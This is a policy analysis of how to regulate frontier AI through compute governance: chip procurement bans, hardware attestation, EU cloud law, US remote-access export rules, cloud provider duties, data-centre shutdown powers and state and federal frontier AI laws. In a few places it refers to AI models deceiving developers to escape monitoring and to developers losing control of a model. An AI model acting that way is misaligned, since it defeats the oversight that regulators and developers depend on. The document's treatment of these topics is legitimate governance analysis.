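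Under the proposal, suppliers would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether their products contain the banned chips. This means checking the information they already have about who made the parts. They would not have to commission an audit, and the statute lets them rely on certifications from their own suppliers.

The standard is a compromise, because the chips in a server can be hard to trace. A server contains many minor chips that regulate power or store small amounts of data, and its manufacturer may have bought the circuit boards ready-made. While Congress debated the ban in 2022, the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups objected that tracing every chip would be difficult and expensive. Congress delayed the ban and dropped language that would have stopped contractors from using the banned chips in their own operations.

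The opposite objection is that the rule favors suppliers with poor records, because they are less likely to discover banned chips. Suppose one company asks its board maker for a list of every chip and finds one from SMIC, while a competitor accepts a general assurance and never learns that its product contains the same chip. The careful company has to replace the chip or lose the sale. The law reduces this problem by protecting contractors from civil liability for reporting banned chips, but it does not cover the cost of looking for them.

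A better standard for AI hardware would require a full list of components for the main processors, memory and network equipment, and a reasonable inquiry for everything else. AI servers are expensive enough to justify the extra paperwork, and the parts that matter most come from only a few manufacturers.

The ban's main limitation for AI governance is that it depends on who made the chip, so it prohibits a cheap memory chip from CXMT but allows a cluster of 100,000 American processors.

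### Security features as a purchasing standard

Governments could use the same buying power to get more secure chips. In a 2025 paper on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", James Petrie and colleagues proposed requiring tamper protection and attestation in chips for high-security government use, or adding the requirement to FedRAMP. Attestation is a signed report from a chip that lets others check the chip's identity and the code it is running.

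High-security agencies are sensible first customers because they benefit from these features themselves. An intelligence agency that runs a secret model on rented machines, for example, needs to know that nobody has opened the server or replaced its firmware.

FedRAMP would take the requirement further. A cloud company could fit the approved chips throughout its data centres and sell the same service to private customers, or it could build a small separate facility for the government and leave its other chips unchanged. The second option becomes more attractive as the other security rules get stricter, because a provider that already needs separate staff and buildings for government work saves little by using the same chips everywhere.

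Petrie and colleagues accept that the standards such a requirement needs do not exist. If a contract asked only for "tamper-resistant" chips, each bidder could define the term for itself. One manufacturer might seal the casing with a sticker, while another might add sensors that erase the chip's secret keys when someone opens the casing.

The US government's purchasing rules for cryptography, the mathematics that protects secret data, are a useful model. Federal agencies must use cryptographic modules that accredited laboratories have tested against the FIPS 140 standard. At the standard's higher levels, a module must detect an intrusion and erase its keys. But FIPS 140 covers a small, well-defined component, while an AI server contains several large, hot processors that technicians may need to repair.

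An equivalent for AI chips would have to specify which attacks the protection must withstand, how long it must hold, who can check the signed reports and what happens after a legitimate repair. Until a standards body settles these points, a purchasing authority could give extra credit for attestation and announce when it will become compulsory. That would give manufacturers time to design the feature without forcing agencies to buy from the only company that claims to have it.

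### No compute threshold in the EU proposals

The articles and annexes of the Cloud and AI Development Act contain no threshold for training compute, chip speed or cluster capacity, and neither do the definitions and procurement articles of the Chips Act 2.0.

The cloud proposal defines "frontier AI" as models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "approach, reach or exceed the current state of the art", together with systems built on them. This wording keeps up with the technology automatically, whereas a fixed figure such as 10^25 operations needs regular revision. But a developer cannot tell from the definition whether a particular model is covered, because experts could easily disagree about whether a model six months behind the leaders "approaches" the state of the art.

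The vague "frontier AI" label causes less trouble than it might because it brings help and imposes no duties. The European Commission could recognise a frontier AI project involving at least three member states as a priority, and the EU would then at least match the computing time those countries contributed, if it had enough available. Officials can compare applicants and choose among them. A law that fined developers for breaking frontier AI duties would need a numerical threshold or a procedure for notifying companies that they were covered.

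### Would a compute trigger fit?

The case for adding a requirement to these laws is the scope and oversight system they already have. The cloud proposal covers public buyers, cloud companies and data-centre projects across the EU. It provides for national authorities that can inspect and fine, independent auditors, and a public register of approved services. A separate AI law would have to create or borrow much of this system.

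The assurance criteria are also fairly easy to update, because the Commission would review them at least every 18 months and could amend them by delegated act. Adding a line that requires attestation in any service using more than a certain amount of computing power might seem simple.

That shortcut would be legally weak. Delegated acts can change only the non-essential parts of an EU law, and the assurance levels exist to protect European control over public cloud services. A rule meant to detect dangerous AI development would serve a different purpose, so a cloud company could reasonably argue that Parliament and the member states had never approved it. The trigger would be legally safer in the law's main text, with a stated safety aim and its own impact assessment.

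Under EU procurement law, requirements and award criteria (the factors used to score bids) must also be linked to the subject matter of the contract. Both June proposals repeat this condition for their own criteria. Suppose a ministry buys a translation service built on a small model, from a developer that is also training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The ministry can ask for tests of the translation model, but it cannot give the bid extra points for tests of the larger model, which is unrelated to the contract.

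The cloud proposal does require some scoring for wider policy reasons. When public bodies buy innovative cloud services or AI systems, they would have to consider the bidder's contribution to European industry, including its use of European hardware. Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* notes that this applies whatever the contract's value. But these criteria must be "ancillary and not decisive", and the proposal does not explain how to apply that limit. For example, if European content is worth five points and the best two bids are otherwise three points apart, the criterion could decide the winner. But bidders would have little reason to try to score well on a criterion that can never change the result.

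Buyers can add criteria beyond those in that article, so a safety criterion would not have to fall under it. A separate criterion could be given more weight, but it would still have to be linked to the product.

The remaining objection is that governments account for only a small share of demand. American federal agencies' AI contracts in 2022 were worth $3.3 billion. Even if all of that had gone on Nvidia's chips, it would have made up only about a fifth of the company's data-centre sales, which were about $15 billion in the financial year covering most of 2022. Two years later those sales were $115 billion, and agencies would have had to spend about $25 billion to keep the same share. Their real share was far smaller, since much of the money went on software and services.

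A small customer can still persuade a manufacturer to add a cheap feature that other buyers also want. Banks and hospitals, for instance, might pay for attestation to protect their data. Manufacturers are harder to persuade when a feature helps governments monitor or limit AI development, because most private customers get nothing from it.

### A draft clause and its problems

The following clause shows what a compute trigger in a European purchasing law might look like. It uses the threshold from the American remote-access rule of November 2026 and the AI Act's figure for training compute.

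> 1. This Article applies where a supplier dedicates AI chips with more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to a contracting authority.
> 2. The supplier shall use chips that resist tampering and can attest to their identity and firmware, in line with standards published by the Commission.
> 3. Where the service includes a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^25 operations, the supplier shall provide the results of an independent evaluation of that model before the service begins.

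The first paragraph would exclude most government users. A ministry with 20,000 staff who each ask an AI model 20 questions a day would need about 140 H100s, assuming that each answer takes 10^15 operations, the chips run at 10 per cent of their theoretical speed and all the questions arrive within eight hours. Those chips have an aggregate TPP of about 2.2 million, less than a fifth of the threshold. The ministry could be using one of the world's most capable models without receiving any test results, because the third paragraph applies only to contracts that satisfy the first.

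A larger buyer could stay below the threshold by signing two contracts for 400 H100s each. Many would not need to split their contracts, because cloud companies usually serve customers from a shared pool without dedicating chips to any of them. Lowering the threshold to 1,000,000 TPP, or about 63 H100s, would cover the ministry if it had its own chips, but would still not cover customers served from a shared pool.

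The second paragraph has no effect until the Commission publishes standards. If the Commission published a standard that no available chip could meet, agencies would either stop buying or use whatever exception the law allowed.

The test in the third paragraph covers only the model being bought, so it misses any stronger model the developer keeps for itself. Extending the duty to every model the developer trains would close that gap but break the link with the contract's subject matter. The cloud company that signs the contract may not know how much compute another company used to train the model, so it would need a contractual right to that information.

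Most of these faults arise because every other requirement depends on the amount of hardware. A better draft would split the clause in two and drop the TPP threshold. Once the standards existed, tamper protection and attestation would apply to services at assurance levels 3 and 4, however many chips they used. The annex would have to cover hardware for this purpose. The evaluation duty would apply to any purchased service that included a model classed as having systemic risk under the AI Act. Buyers would then benefit from changes to the 10^25 threshold, and from the Commission's power to designate models below it, without an amendment to the purchasing law.

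This version would protect public bodies better than the first draft, but it would not apply to a private developer that rented 100,000 chips for a training run, because no public body would be a party to the rental contract.

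## Placing the duty in cloud, data-centre or cybersecurity law

A developer that never sells to the government may still rent chips from a cloud company, so a law that binds the cloud company can influence the developer. Legislators can also influence developers by regulating data-centre owners and the manufacturers that supply their servers.

Egan and Heim, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), proposed that American cloud companies identify customers who rent very large amounts of AI computing power and report the risky ones to the government. Heim and colleagues, in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), developed this into four jobs for compute providers: protecting AI systems from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules.

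### The case for binding compute providers

A regulator would have few companies to supervise. In Europe, three companies dominate the cloud market, so duties on a handful of firms would cover most rented computing power.

Large customers are also easy to notice, because they usually have to reserve chips before training starts and the provider keeps records of what they use.

Providers can also refuse service. If a foreign developer ignores a regulator, a fine may take years to collect, but a cloud company can close the developer's account the same day.

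### Privacy, private data centres and hidden workloads

Customers put trade secrets and personal data on rented machines, and many would object to a provider inspecting that material for the government. Heim and colleagues respond that providers can do much of what a duty would require with information they already collect, without reading a customer's code or data. That is true of identity checks and records of chip use, but a duty to establish what a customer is building would require closer inspection. It would also create a conflict of interest, because several large cloud companies train models that compete with their customers'.

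The second objection is that some developers don't need a provider. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so no independent company can question or refuse an order for computing power. A law can cover such developers by binding whoever possesses the hardware, as Executive Order 14110 did for large clusters. But the regulator then relies on the developer's own report and loses the second source of information that made regulating providers attractive. Strict duties on cloud companies alone would give developers another reason to build their own data centres.

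Providers also know less about what their customers use computing for than about how much they buy. A company that rents 5,000 H100s for 60 days and runs them at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed performs about 10^25 operations. The provider can estimate that total, but the bill would be the same whether the customer had trained one large model, trained twenty small ones or answered users' questions. Power use and network traffic offer clues, though a customer trying to hide a training run could disguise some of them.

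This problem is older than modern AI. In 2008 a company asked the Commerce Department how export rules applied to cloud computing, explaining that a provider could not see which application a customer was running. In its reply, Commerce's export bureau, BIS (2009), accepted that some existing limits on who could use a computer were impractical once a service drew on many machines at once.

Provider duties are most reliable when they depend on who the customer is and how much computing power it uses. The American rule of November 2026 depends mainly on those two facts.

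### Who needs a licence under the American rule

The rule took effect on 19 November as an "interim final rule", so it applies while Commerce collects comments. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around limits on chip shipments by renting the same chips in third countries. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists the dangers Commerce saw, including faster development of weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

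A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a foreign data centre if it knows the site will give restricted companies access to chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000, or about 760 H100s. Restricted companies are those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

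Suppose an American manufacturer sells 1,000 H100s to a data centre in Norway, which plans to rent 800 of them to a Chinese games company. Those 800 chips have an aggregate TPP of about 12.7 million, so the manufacturer needs a licence. It would also need one if the customer were a Norwegian company that will use the chips to train a model for a Chinese company. WilmerHale points out that the rule has no exception for foreign data centres that American companies operate, so the manufacturer would still need a licence if the data centre had an American owner.

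If the chips were in Virginia, the Chinese company could rent 800 of them without triggering the rule. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule does not cover chips in an American data centre because they have never been exported. In January 2024, Commerce proposed customer checks that would have applied to such a rental, but it never finished that regulation.

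The rule also requires suppliers to get a licence before sending covered chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer's intended use, because Commerce considers these countries likely routes for diversion. Buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends Commerce a monthly report. Each report lists the product, its TPP, the quantity, the date and the parties, which gives officials a running record of where many of the chips went.

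### The knowledge test and customer checks

Under the export regulations, a supplier "knows" a fact if it is aware of a high probability that the fact is true. To show that it did not know about a prohibited use, a supplier has to obtain information about the data centre's customer checks and be able to give it to Commerce. The checks must cover whether people or companies from the restricted places own or control a customer, directly or indirectly. Commerce included ownership so that companies could not escape the rule by restructuring or spinning off a subsidiary.

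If the data-centre operator refuses to answer, or cannot, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. In the Norwegian example, the operator might reply that its contracts forbid it to name customers. The manufacturer would then have to find another way to verify the customers, apply for a licence or cancel the sale.

Ignorance counts against the supplier here, which is a better incentive than the one in the federal ban on buying Chinese-made chips, where a supplier that asks few questions is less likely to discover a problem. The drawback is that a server manufacturer has to examine its customers' customers, including companies that have never dealt with the manufacturer and may compete with it.

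### Later changes of use

A data centre can change its customers after the chips arrive. The US Commerce Department treats a switch from a permitted to a prohibited use as a "transfer (in-country)", a category that export law already controls. The owner, operator or other party making the transfer must then obtain a licence, even if it took no part in the original shipment.

When a sale needs no licence, the supplier must tell the recipient at the time of sale that a later switch to the restricted use will require one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) interprets the rule as also creating a continuing duty to monitor, because a party that learns of a change may have to notify Commerce and seek authorisation.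 A manufacturer would therefore be wise to include a right to information in its sales contract.

Commerce can also tell particular companies by letter that they need a licence for specified products or destinations. This power helps when a customer stays just below the threshold, but it makes the trigger less predictable, since a company can comply with the published threshold and still receive a letter.

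### The 90-day transition and the recommender exemption

Data centres that already provided restricted companies with computing power above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. That deadline falls 29 days after the comment period closes, so operators have to apply without knowing whether Commerce will revise the rule. Morrison Foerster notes that an operator that continues without a licence may "face future export restrictions". Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect had 30 days to arrive under the old conditions.

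Commerce will need staff to review applications case by case within the transition period. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 2683, Remote Access Security Act*, which costs a bill to regulate remote access, estimates that BIS would need seven more employees to write regulations, process applications and find unlicensed exporters. If 100 data centres applied under the new rule, seven people would have about 14 applications each, and every application could involve tracing the owners of several customers.

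The main exemption is for a "commercial recommender system" that only ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content. A supplier or operator relying on the exemption must report to Commerce. For example, a Chinese online shop could rent 2,000 H100s in Norway to decide which shoes to show each visitor. It would lose the exemption if it used the same system to write descriptions of the shoes, because the definition excludes anything that generates new content.

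In this case, a provider has to know what its customer is running, as it does when an unrestricted customer might be training models for a restricted company. A customer could say it runs a recommender system but train a language model on the same chips at night. A customer list and a chip count would not reveal that training, so the provider would need contractual audit rights or technical monitoring.

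### Commerce's earlier position on cloud services

The rule may exceed Commerce's powers. In its 2009 reply, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that the export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider was not shipping or transmitting any product, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore had no general duty to ask about a customer's nationality. BIS restated this view in 2014, in advice about software that customers use online without downloading.

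An American who knowingly helped a missile or chemical weapons programme by renting out computers could still need a licence. In May 2025 Commerce widened its warnings, saying that supplying chips to a cloud company that trains models for Chinese firms was a red flag for prohibited military or weapons uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. But Commerce still had no general control on renting out chips.

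The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the government control exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, as well as certain activities by Americans connected with weapons or foreign military intelligence. Under the text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act*, the government could also control foreign persons' remote access to controlled items.

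WilmerHale reports that BIS itself had pressed for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the statute. The bill had not become law when Commerce issued the rule, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. But legislators have also proposed adding remote-access terms to the annual defence bill.

### What a challenger would argue

A company challenging the rule would start with the text of the 2018 Act. If a Norwegian operator rents chips to a Chinese customer, the chips stay where they are and the customer receives only the results of its calculations. The challenger would argue that this is a service, and that Congress let Commerce regulate services only for a short list of military and weapons purposes.

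It would then point to Commerce's 2009 opinion disclaiming the power. Companies built data centres and signed leases while that opinion was in force, and an agency that had wanted the power for years would have had little reason to disclaim it.

The House debate would also support the argument that BIS lacks authority over remote access under existing law. In the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Representative Mike Lawler, said that physical export controls did not apply to remote access under existing laws and regulations. Representative Gabe Amo, speaking for the Democrats, described the bill as giving BIS statutory authority. CBO similarly wrote that BIS was "not authorized" to require licences for remote access.

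The bill also contains limits that the rule lacks. The new power would cover remote access only if the Commerce secretary determines that the use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Commerce would also have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned regulations and their likely economic effects. A challenger could argue that the rule claims the bill's power without its conditions.

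### What the government would argue

The government's best reply is that the rule controls chips, because it requires a licence to ship or transfer hardware. Export law has long made licences depend on how the recipient will use a product, so on this view renting the chips to a restricted company is a prohibited end use. According to Greenberg Traurig, Commerce describes the rule as a logical extension of its existing limits on shipping chips to companies with Chinese parents.

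The 2009 opinion partly supports this. Some computers were exported from the United States under an exception that barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them, even remotely. BIS advised that those limits still applied when the owner used an identifiable machine to sell a computing service, although the service itself was outside the regulations. A January 2026 rule on chips bound for China makes customer checks against unauthorised remote access a licence condition (Federal Register, 2026). The government could cite both as examples of controlling access through the hardware. A challenger would answer that those exporters had accepted the conditions in return for permission to ship.

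For later changes, the government would rely on the definition of an in-country transfer, which covers a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country, even if the chips don't move.

It would also play down the unfinished bill. Legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has, and courts usually give little weight to a bill that never passed. Amo said only that existing laws did not "explicitly" cover remote access, and CBO's sentence followed a description of BIS's current regulations, which BIS can change. Not everyone in Congress thought Commerce had to wait. Yeni Şafak's *US senator demands 'immediate action' on China AI chip loopholes* describes a letter in which Senator Maria Cantwell invoked the 2018 Act and blamed the Commerce secretary for leaving overseas data-centre loopholes open.

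### Which parts of the rule are most exposed

A court could uphold some parts of the rule and reject others.

| Part of the rule | Power the government can cite | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to ship chips to a data centre that will serve restricted companies | Control of exports by end use | The prohibited use is a service that Commerce had said was outside the regulations |
| Licence when an operator changes its customers | Control of in-country transfers | The chips stay with the same operator in the same place |
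| Licence to continue a service that began before the rule | None clearly identified | No new shipment or change of use takes place |
| Treating some past shipments as violations | A 2023 control on chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent | Companies had relied on Commerce's earlier advice |

The first part looks fairly safe, because the supplier is exporting a product and knows its intended use. The third is much weaker. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the 90-day licence would lift or define "significant" computing power for this purpose.

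The dispute about past shipments concerns data centres whose main remote user is a restricted company. Suppose an exporter sent 1,000 H100s to Malaysia in 2024, and a Chinese company has rented 600 of them ever since. Commerce now interprets its 2023 rule as requiring a licence for that shipment if the exporter knew about the planned rental, and it wants companies in this position to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims about earlier deployments contestable. A company could argue that it had no fair warning, particularly since the 2023 rule did not expressly mention computing services.

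Companies may find it difficult to challenge the rule in court. The 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency. A company would probably have to show that Commerce had acted wholly outside its powers, or wait for a penalty and contest the rule then. Few suppliers would risk either when Commerce also decides their other licence applications, so the rule could apply for years without a clear answer on whether it is lawful.

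### A statute for remote access

Legislation would settle most of the question, but the House bill contains no compute threshold and could apply to any controlled item that a foreign person uses over a network. Baker McKenzie, in *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), expects it to cover online software as well as rented machines, although the required finding of serious risk would probably exclude many ordinary services. Because the bill does not require an export, it could also reach a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia.

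The Senate version applies to "cloud infrastructure services", such as servers, processors and storage, according to Senator McCormick's office (2025). That would exclude most software companies, but IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an AI policy institute, recommends expanding the definition. ITI (2025), a technology trade association, warned that controls on remote access could make American companies less competitive and asked for the bill to be refined further.

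A drafter could meet part of both concerns by defining the service broadly and limiting the duty to customers above a stated amount of computing power. This would exclude an accounting program used by a Chinese company, but a provider could not avoid the duty by calling its rented cluster a "software platform". The statute should also state whether existing leases need a licence, because Commerce's present authority is weakest there.

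### AI amendments to the British cybersecurity bill

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require data centres to manage security risks and report serious incidents. Supporters of tighter AI regulation have sought to amend it. One amendment would create last-resort powers to shut down data centres, and others, in the Lords, would bring AI developers into the bill. In September 2026 the government answered that the bill is technology-neutral, meaning that its duties depend on how important a service is, regardless of the technology it uses.

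That is a good answer on AI developers, because a developer could protect its network well, report every outage and still release a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks. To deal with that danger, the amendments would need a definition of a frontier model, tests of its capabilities and a regulator able to judge the results, which would in effect put a frontier AI law inside a bill about the reliability of computer systems.

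Protecting a model's weights from theft fits much better in cybersecurity law than other developer duties do, because it is ordinary cybersecurity. A bill could require any company to protect files whose theft would endanger the public. That wording is technology-neutral and would cover both a frontier developer and a laboratory holding dangerous biological data.

The government's answer is less convincing on shutdown powers, because a legislator can write those without mentioning AI. A power to disconnect a data centre that poses an immediate threat to life would apply whether its servers were running an AI system its developer could not control or directing an attack on hospitals. As introduced in November 2025, the bill already let the Secretary of State direct regulated companies to take action for national security. An explicit shutdown power might therefore add less than its supporters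 hope, but operators would know what to prepare for and Parliament could set the limits in advance.

Those limits matter because data centres have many customers. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, of which an AI developer rents 6,000 and a hospital group rents 300. Cutting the site's power to stop the developer's dangerous system would also take the hospitals' records offline. A better law would first allow an order to suspend one customer's work and cut its network access, and would allow closure of the whole site only if that failed. It would also name the official who may give the order, require the operator to preserve its logs, and have a judge review the order within a day or two.

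Even a well-designed power has limited reach, because closing a British data centre stops only the copy of a model running there, not any copy the developer keeps in another country. Operators would also need to rehearse isolating a single customer, since a site built never to lose electricity may have no quick way to do it.

Australia is also planning standards for data centres and AI. Its data-centre standards could reasonably cover security, customer records and emergency isolation, but model testing belongs in the AI standards because a data-centre operator seldom controls the model.

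### Duties that suit infrastructure law

The dividing line is what the provider can see and control.

| Duty | Suitable for infrastructure law? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identify large customers and their owners | Yes | The provider already signs contracts with them and bills them |
| Record chips, hours and locations | Yes | The provider needs most of this to run its business |
| Report use above a compute threshold | Yes | The provider can calculate the maximum, though it cannot see use elsewhere |
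| Protect hardware and stored model weights | Partly | The developer also holds copies and controls who can open them |
| Suspend a customer on an official order | Yes, with safeguards | The provider can act quickly but should not judge the danger itself |
| Establish what a customer is training | Partly | Usage data gives clues, but certainty requires access to private work |
| Test a model for dangerous abilities | No | Only the developer can provide full access and fix the faults |
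| Publish a safety plan or report a model's misbehaviour | No | The provider does not decide how the developer trains or releases the model |

Duties on providers can still make duties on developers easier to enforce. Suppose a company rents 30,000 H100s for 90 days. The chips could perform about 2.3 × 10^26 operations at full speed, or about 9 × 10^25 at 40 per cent of that speed. The provider cannot tell whether the customer will train a model above 10^26 operations, but it can report before the run begins that the customer might. The regulator can then ask the developer for its own estimate and, if the model is covered, for its safety plan.

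For companies with their own data centres, the law should place the same reporting duty on the cluster's owner. An owner that also develops the model would be reporting on itself, so the regulator would need another source of information, such as the monthly reports that chip suppliers now send to Commerce for some shipments to the five named countries.

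## Writing a separate law for frontier AI

Cloud providers can tell a regulator who is renting a large cluster, but only the developer can test the model and correct its faults. A separate law on frontier AI directly requires the developer to do both.

A separate frontier law can bind every developer above its trigger. A company that trains models in its own data centre and sells nothing to the government escapes purchasing rules and most duties on cloud providers, but it would still have to comply with this law. The legislature can also define the law's terms for AI, so that officials do not have to stretch the meaning of words like "export" to cover a chatbot. It can create a regulator with the staff to judge technical evidence, and it can give companies the right to a hearing and an appeal.

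Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, that the federal government will have to regulate AI if it becomes a grave national security problem within a few years, and that the government cannot assemble the necessary specialists in days or even months. In Bullock's view, a modest law passed now would give officials practice before they need stronger powers.

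### California's SB 53

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model it intends to take above the compute threshold. If it also exceeds the revenue threshold, it becomes a large frontier developer with heavier duties.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report is short and includes the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident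 must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

Large developers must write, publish and follow a safety plan, which the law calls a "frontier AI framework". The plan covers how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, responds to them and protects unreleased model weights. The developer must review the plan every year and justify any material change within 30 days. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally, which a government would never see as a customer.

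The company decides how demanding its plan is, and though it must follow what it has written, a vague plan is easy to follow. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies with the law by publishing a framework that describes its practices only cursorily.

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if somebody could soon be killed or badly hurt. The definition of an incident is narrow, so a developer does not have to report the theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, unless it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

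The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish the basic report and disclose incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty if they don't. Whistleblower protection applies to both groups. Employees who manage critical safety risks can report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities even if the company has broken no law, and can sue if it retaliates.

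Legislators narrowed the bill before it passed. The version that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed in July 2025 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not. Amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later California Legislature analysis.

### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, also called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, have much the same structure as California's SB 53 but stricter terms. The Future of Privacy Forum compared them with SB 53 and the federal draft of June 2026. Both give developers 72 hours to report an incident after discovering it, while California gives them 15 days. Both also allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations and require large developers to keep ownership information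 on file with the state.

New York's Department of Financial Services has some power to write rules under the RAISE Act, so it could ask for more detail than xAI gives in California. Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise Californian software companies as closely as the federal Commerce Department could.

Illinois requires large developers to undergo outside audits. Its auditors must have "demonstrated competence", but the state does not license them, and the law gives no agency explicit power to fill in the details. Because each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, Bullock expects auditors to compete by making as little trouble as possible for their clients. A licensing system could counter this because lax auditors would risk losing their licenses.

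### The Great American AI Act draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the 269-page Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. It covered much more than frontier models, including school curriculums and notices of AI-related layoffs.

Its safety provisions borrowed heavily from the state laws but added a federal regulator. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the draft would have established the testing office CAISI in statute, authorised $100 million a year for it and let it pay technical experts above normal government rates. CAISI would have licensed "independent verification organizations" to audit large developers. These organizations would have examined each developer twice a year, and more often if CAISI's director asked, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American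 AI Act* (2026). They would have checked whether each developer followed its safety plan and whether the plan was good enough.

In exchange, for three years states would have lost the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating" AI model development. The federal transparency and audit duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

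Bullock called this the best federal framework proposed so far but judged that it would do more harm than good as written. The proposed changes would protect whistleblowers who report either serious dangers or breaches of federal law, penalise developers that ignore their auditors, and limit the preemption of state law to subjects the federal rules would cover.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July the sponsors moved the safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act. The Act has three tiers of developers, and those in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

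| Tier | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Publish transparency reports; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Large frontier developer | Follow a safety plan that meets federal minimum requirements; undergo an annual compliance audit; report on risks from internal use; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier developer | Have a licensed verifier assess whether the plan and safeguards are adequate, at least every six months |

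The bill, from the U.S. House of Representatives, requires companies to report theft of model weights and loss of control even if nobody is hurt. Each day of a violation carries a separate penalty of up to $1 million, so a company that published its safety plan 60 days late could owe up to $60 million.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules and license the verifiers. The bill contains no general funding for this office, although large developers would pay a registration fee. The Under Secretary could not refuse a registration, so it would not be a licence to operate.

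The verifier would send its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it will do about any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether that is enough. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, but it would be immune from most lawsuits over harm those models caused.

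The July bill adopts some of the fixes Bullock proposed. Its preemption clause is narrower, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill has no whistleblower section.

### Whether safety practices must be adequate

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. The group argues that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments over the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented this.

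The text of the FRONTIER Act largely supports the objection. A verifier must judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, but the developer has to do little more than respond. It could face a penalty for refusing the verifier access or failing to reply. If it replied that it planned to change nothing, and the verifier found that answer inadequate, the bill would not fine it for the weak safeguards. The government could step in only if the danger became imminent. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants officials to be able to make companies fix problems earlier.

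The minimum requirements for safety plans offer a partial answer. The Under Secretary must write these requirements, and large developers must follow plans that meet them, so a determined official might use them to demand particular safeguards. Developers would probably argue that the bill only lists topics for the plan to address. Bullock warned of a similar problem in the June draft, because courts have become sceptical of agencies that read broad powers into general wording.

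The bill's definition of adequacy is also open to question, because safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected loss is $5 billion, so a verifier who simply compared the two figures would approve it. This test allows more useful models to pose more danger. A drafter could prevent that by capping the risk regardless of the benefits.

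ARI wants the government to set mandatory standards and test models against them before release. Government staff would run the tests until a market of approved private auditors develops. This would close the gap, but it requires agreed tests, which evaluators don't yet have.

### Anthropic's models and export controls

On 12 June 2026, eight days after the sponsors released their draft, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Bullock explains that the department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to one of them, Fable 5, and that in practice this meant withdrawing it from everyone. Anthropic presumably could not establish every user's nationality. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).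 The government also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time.

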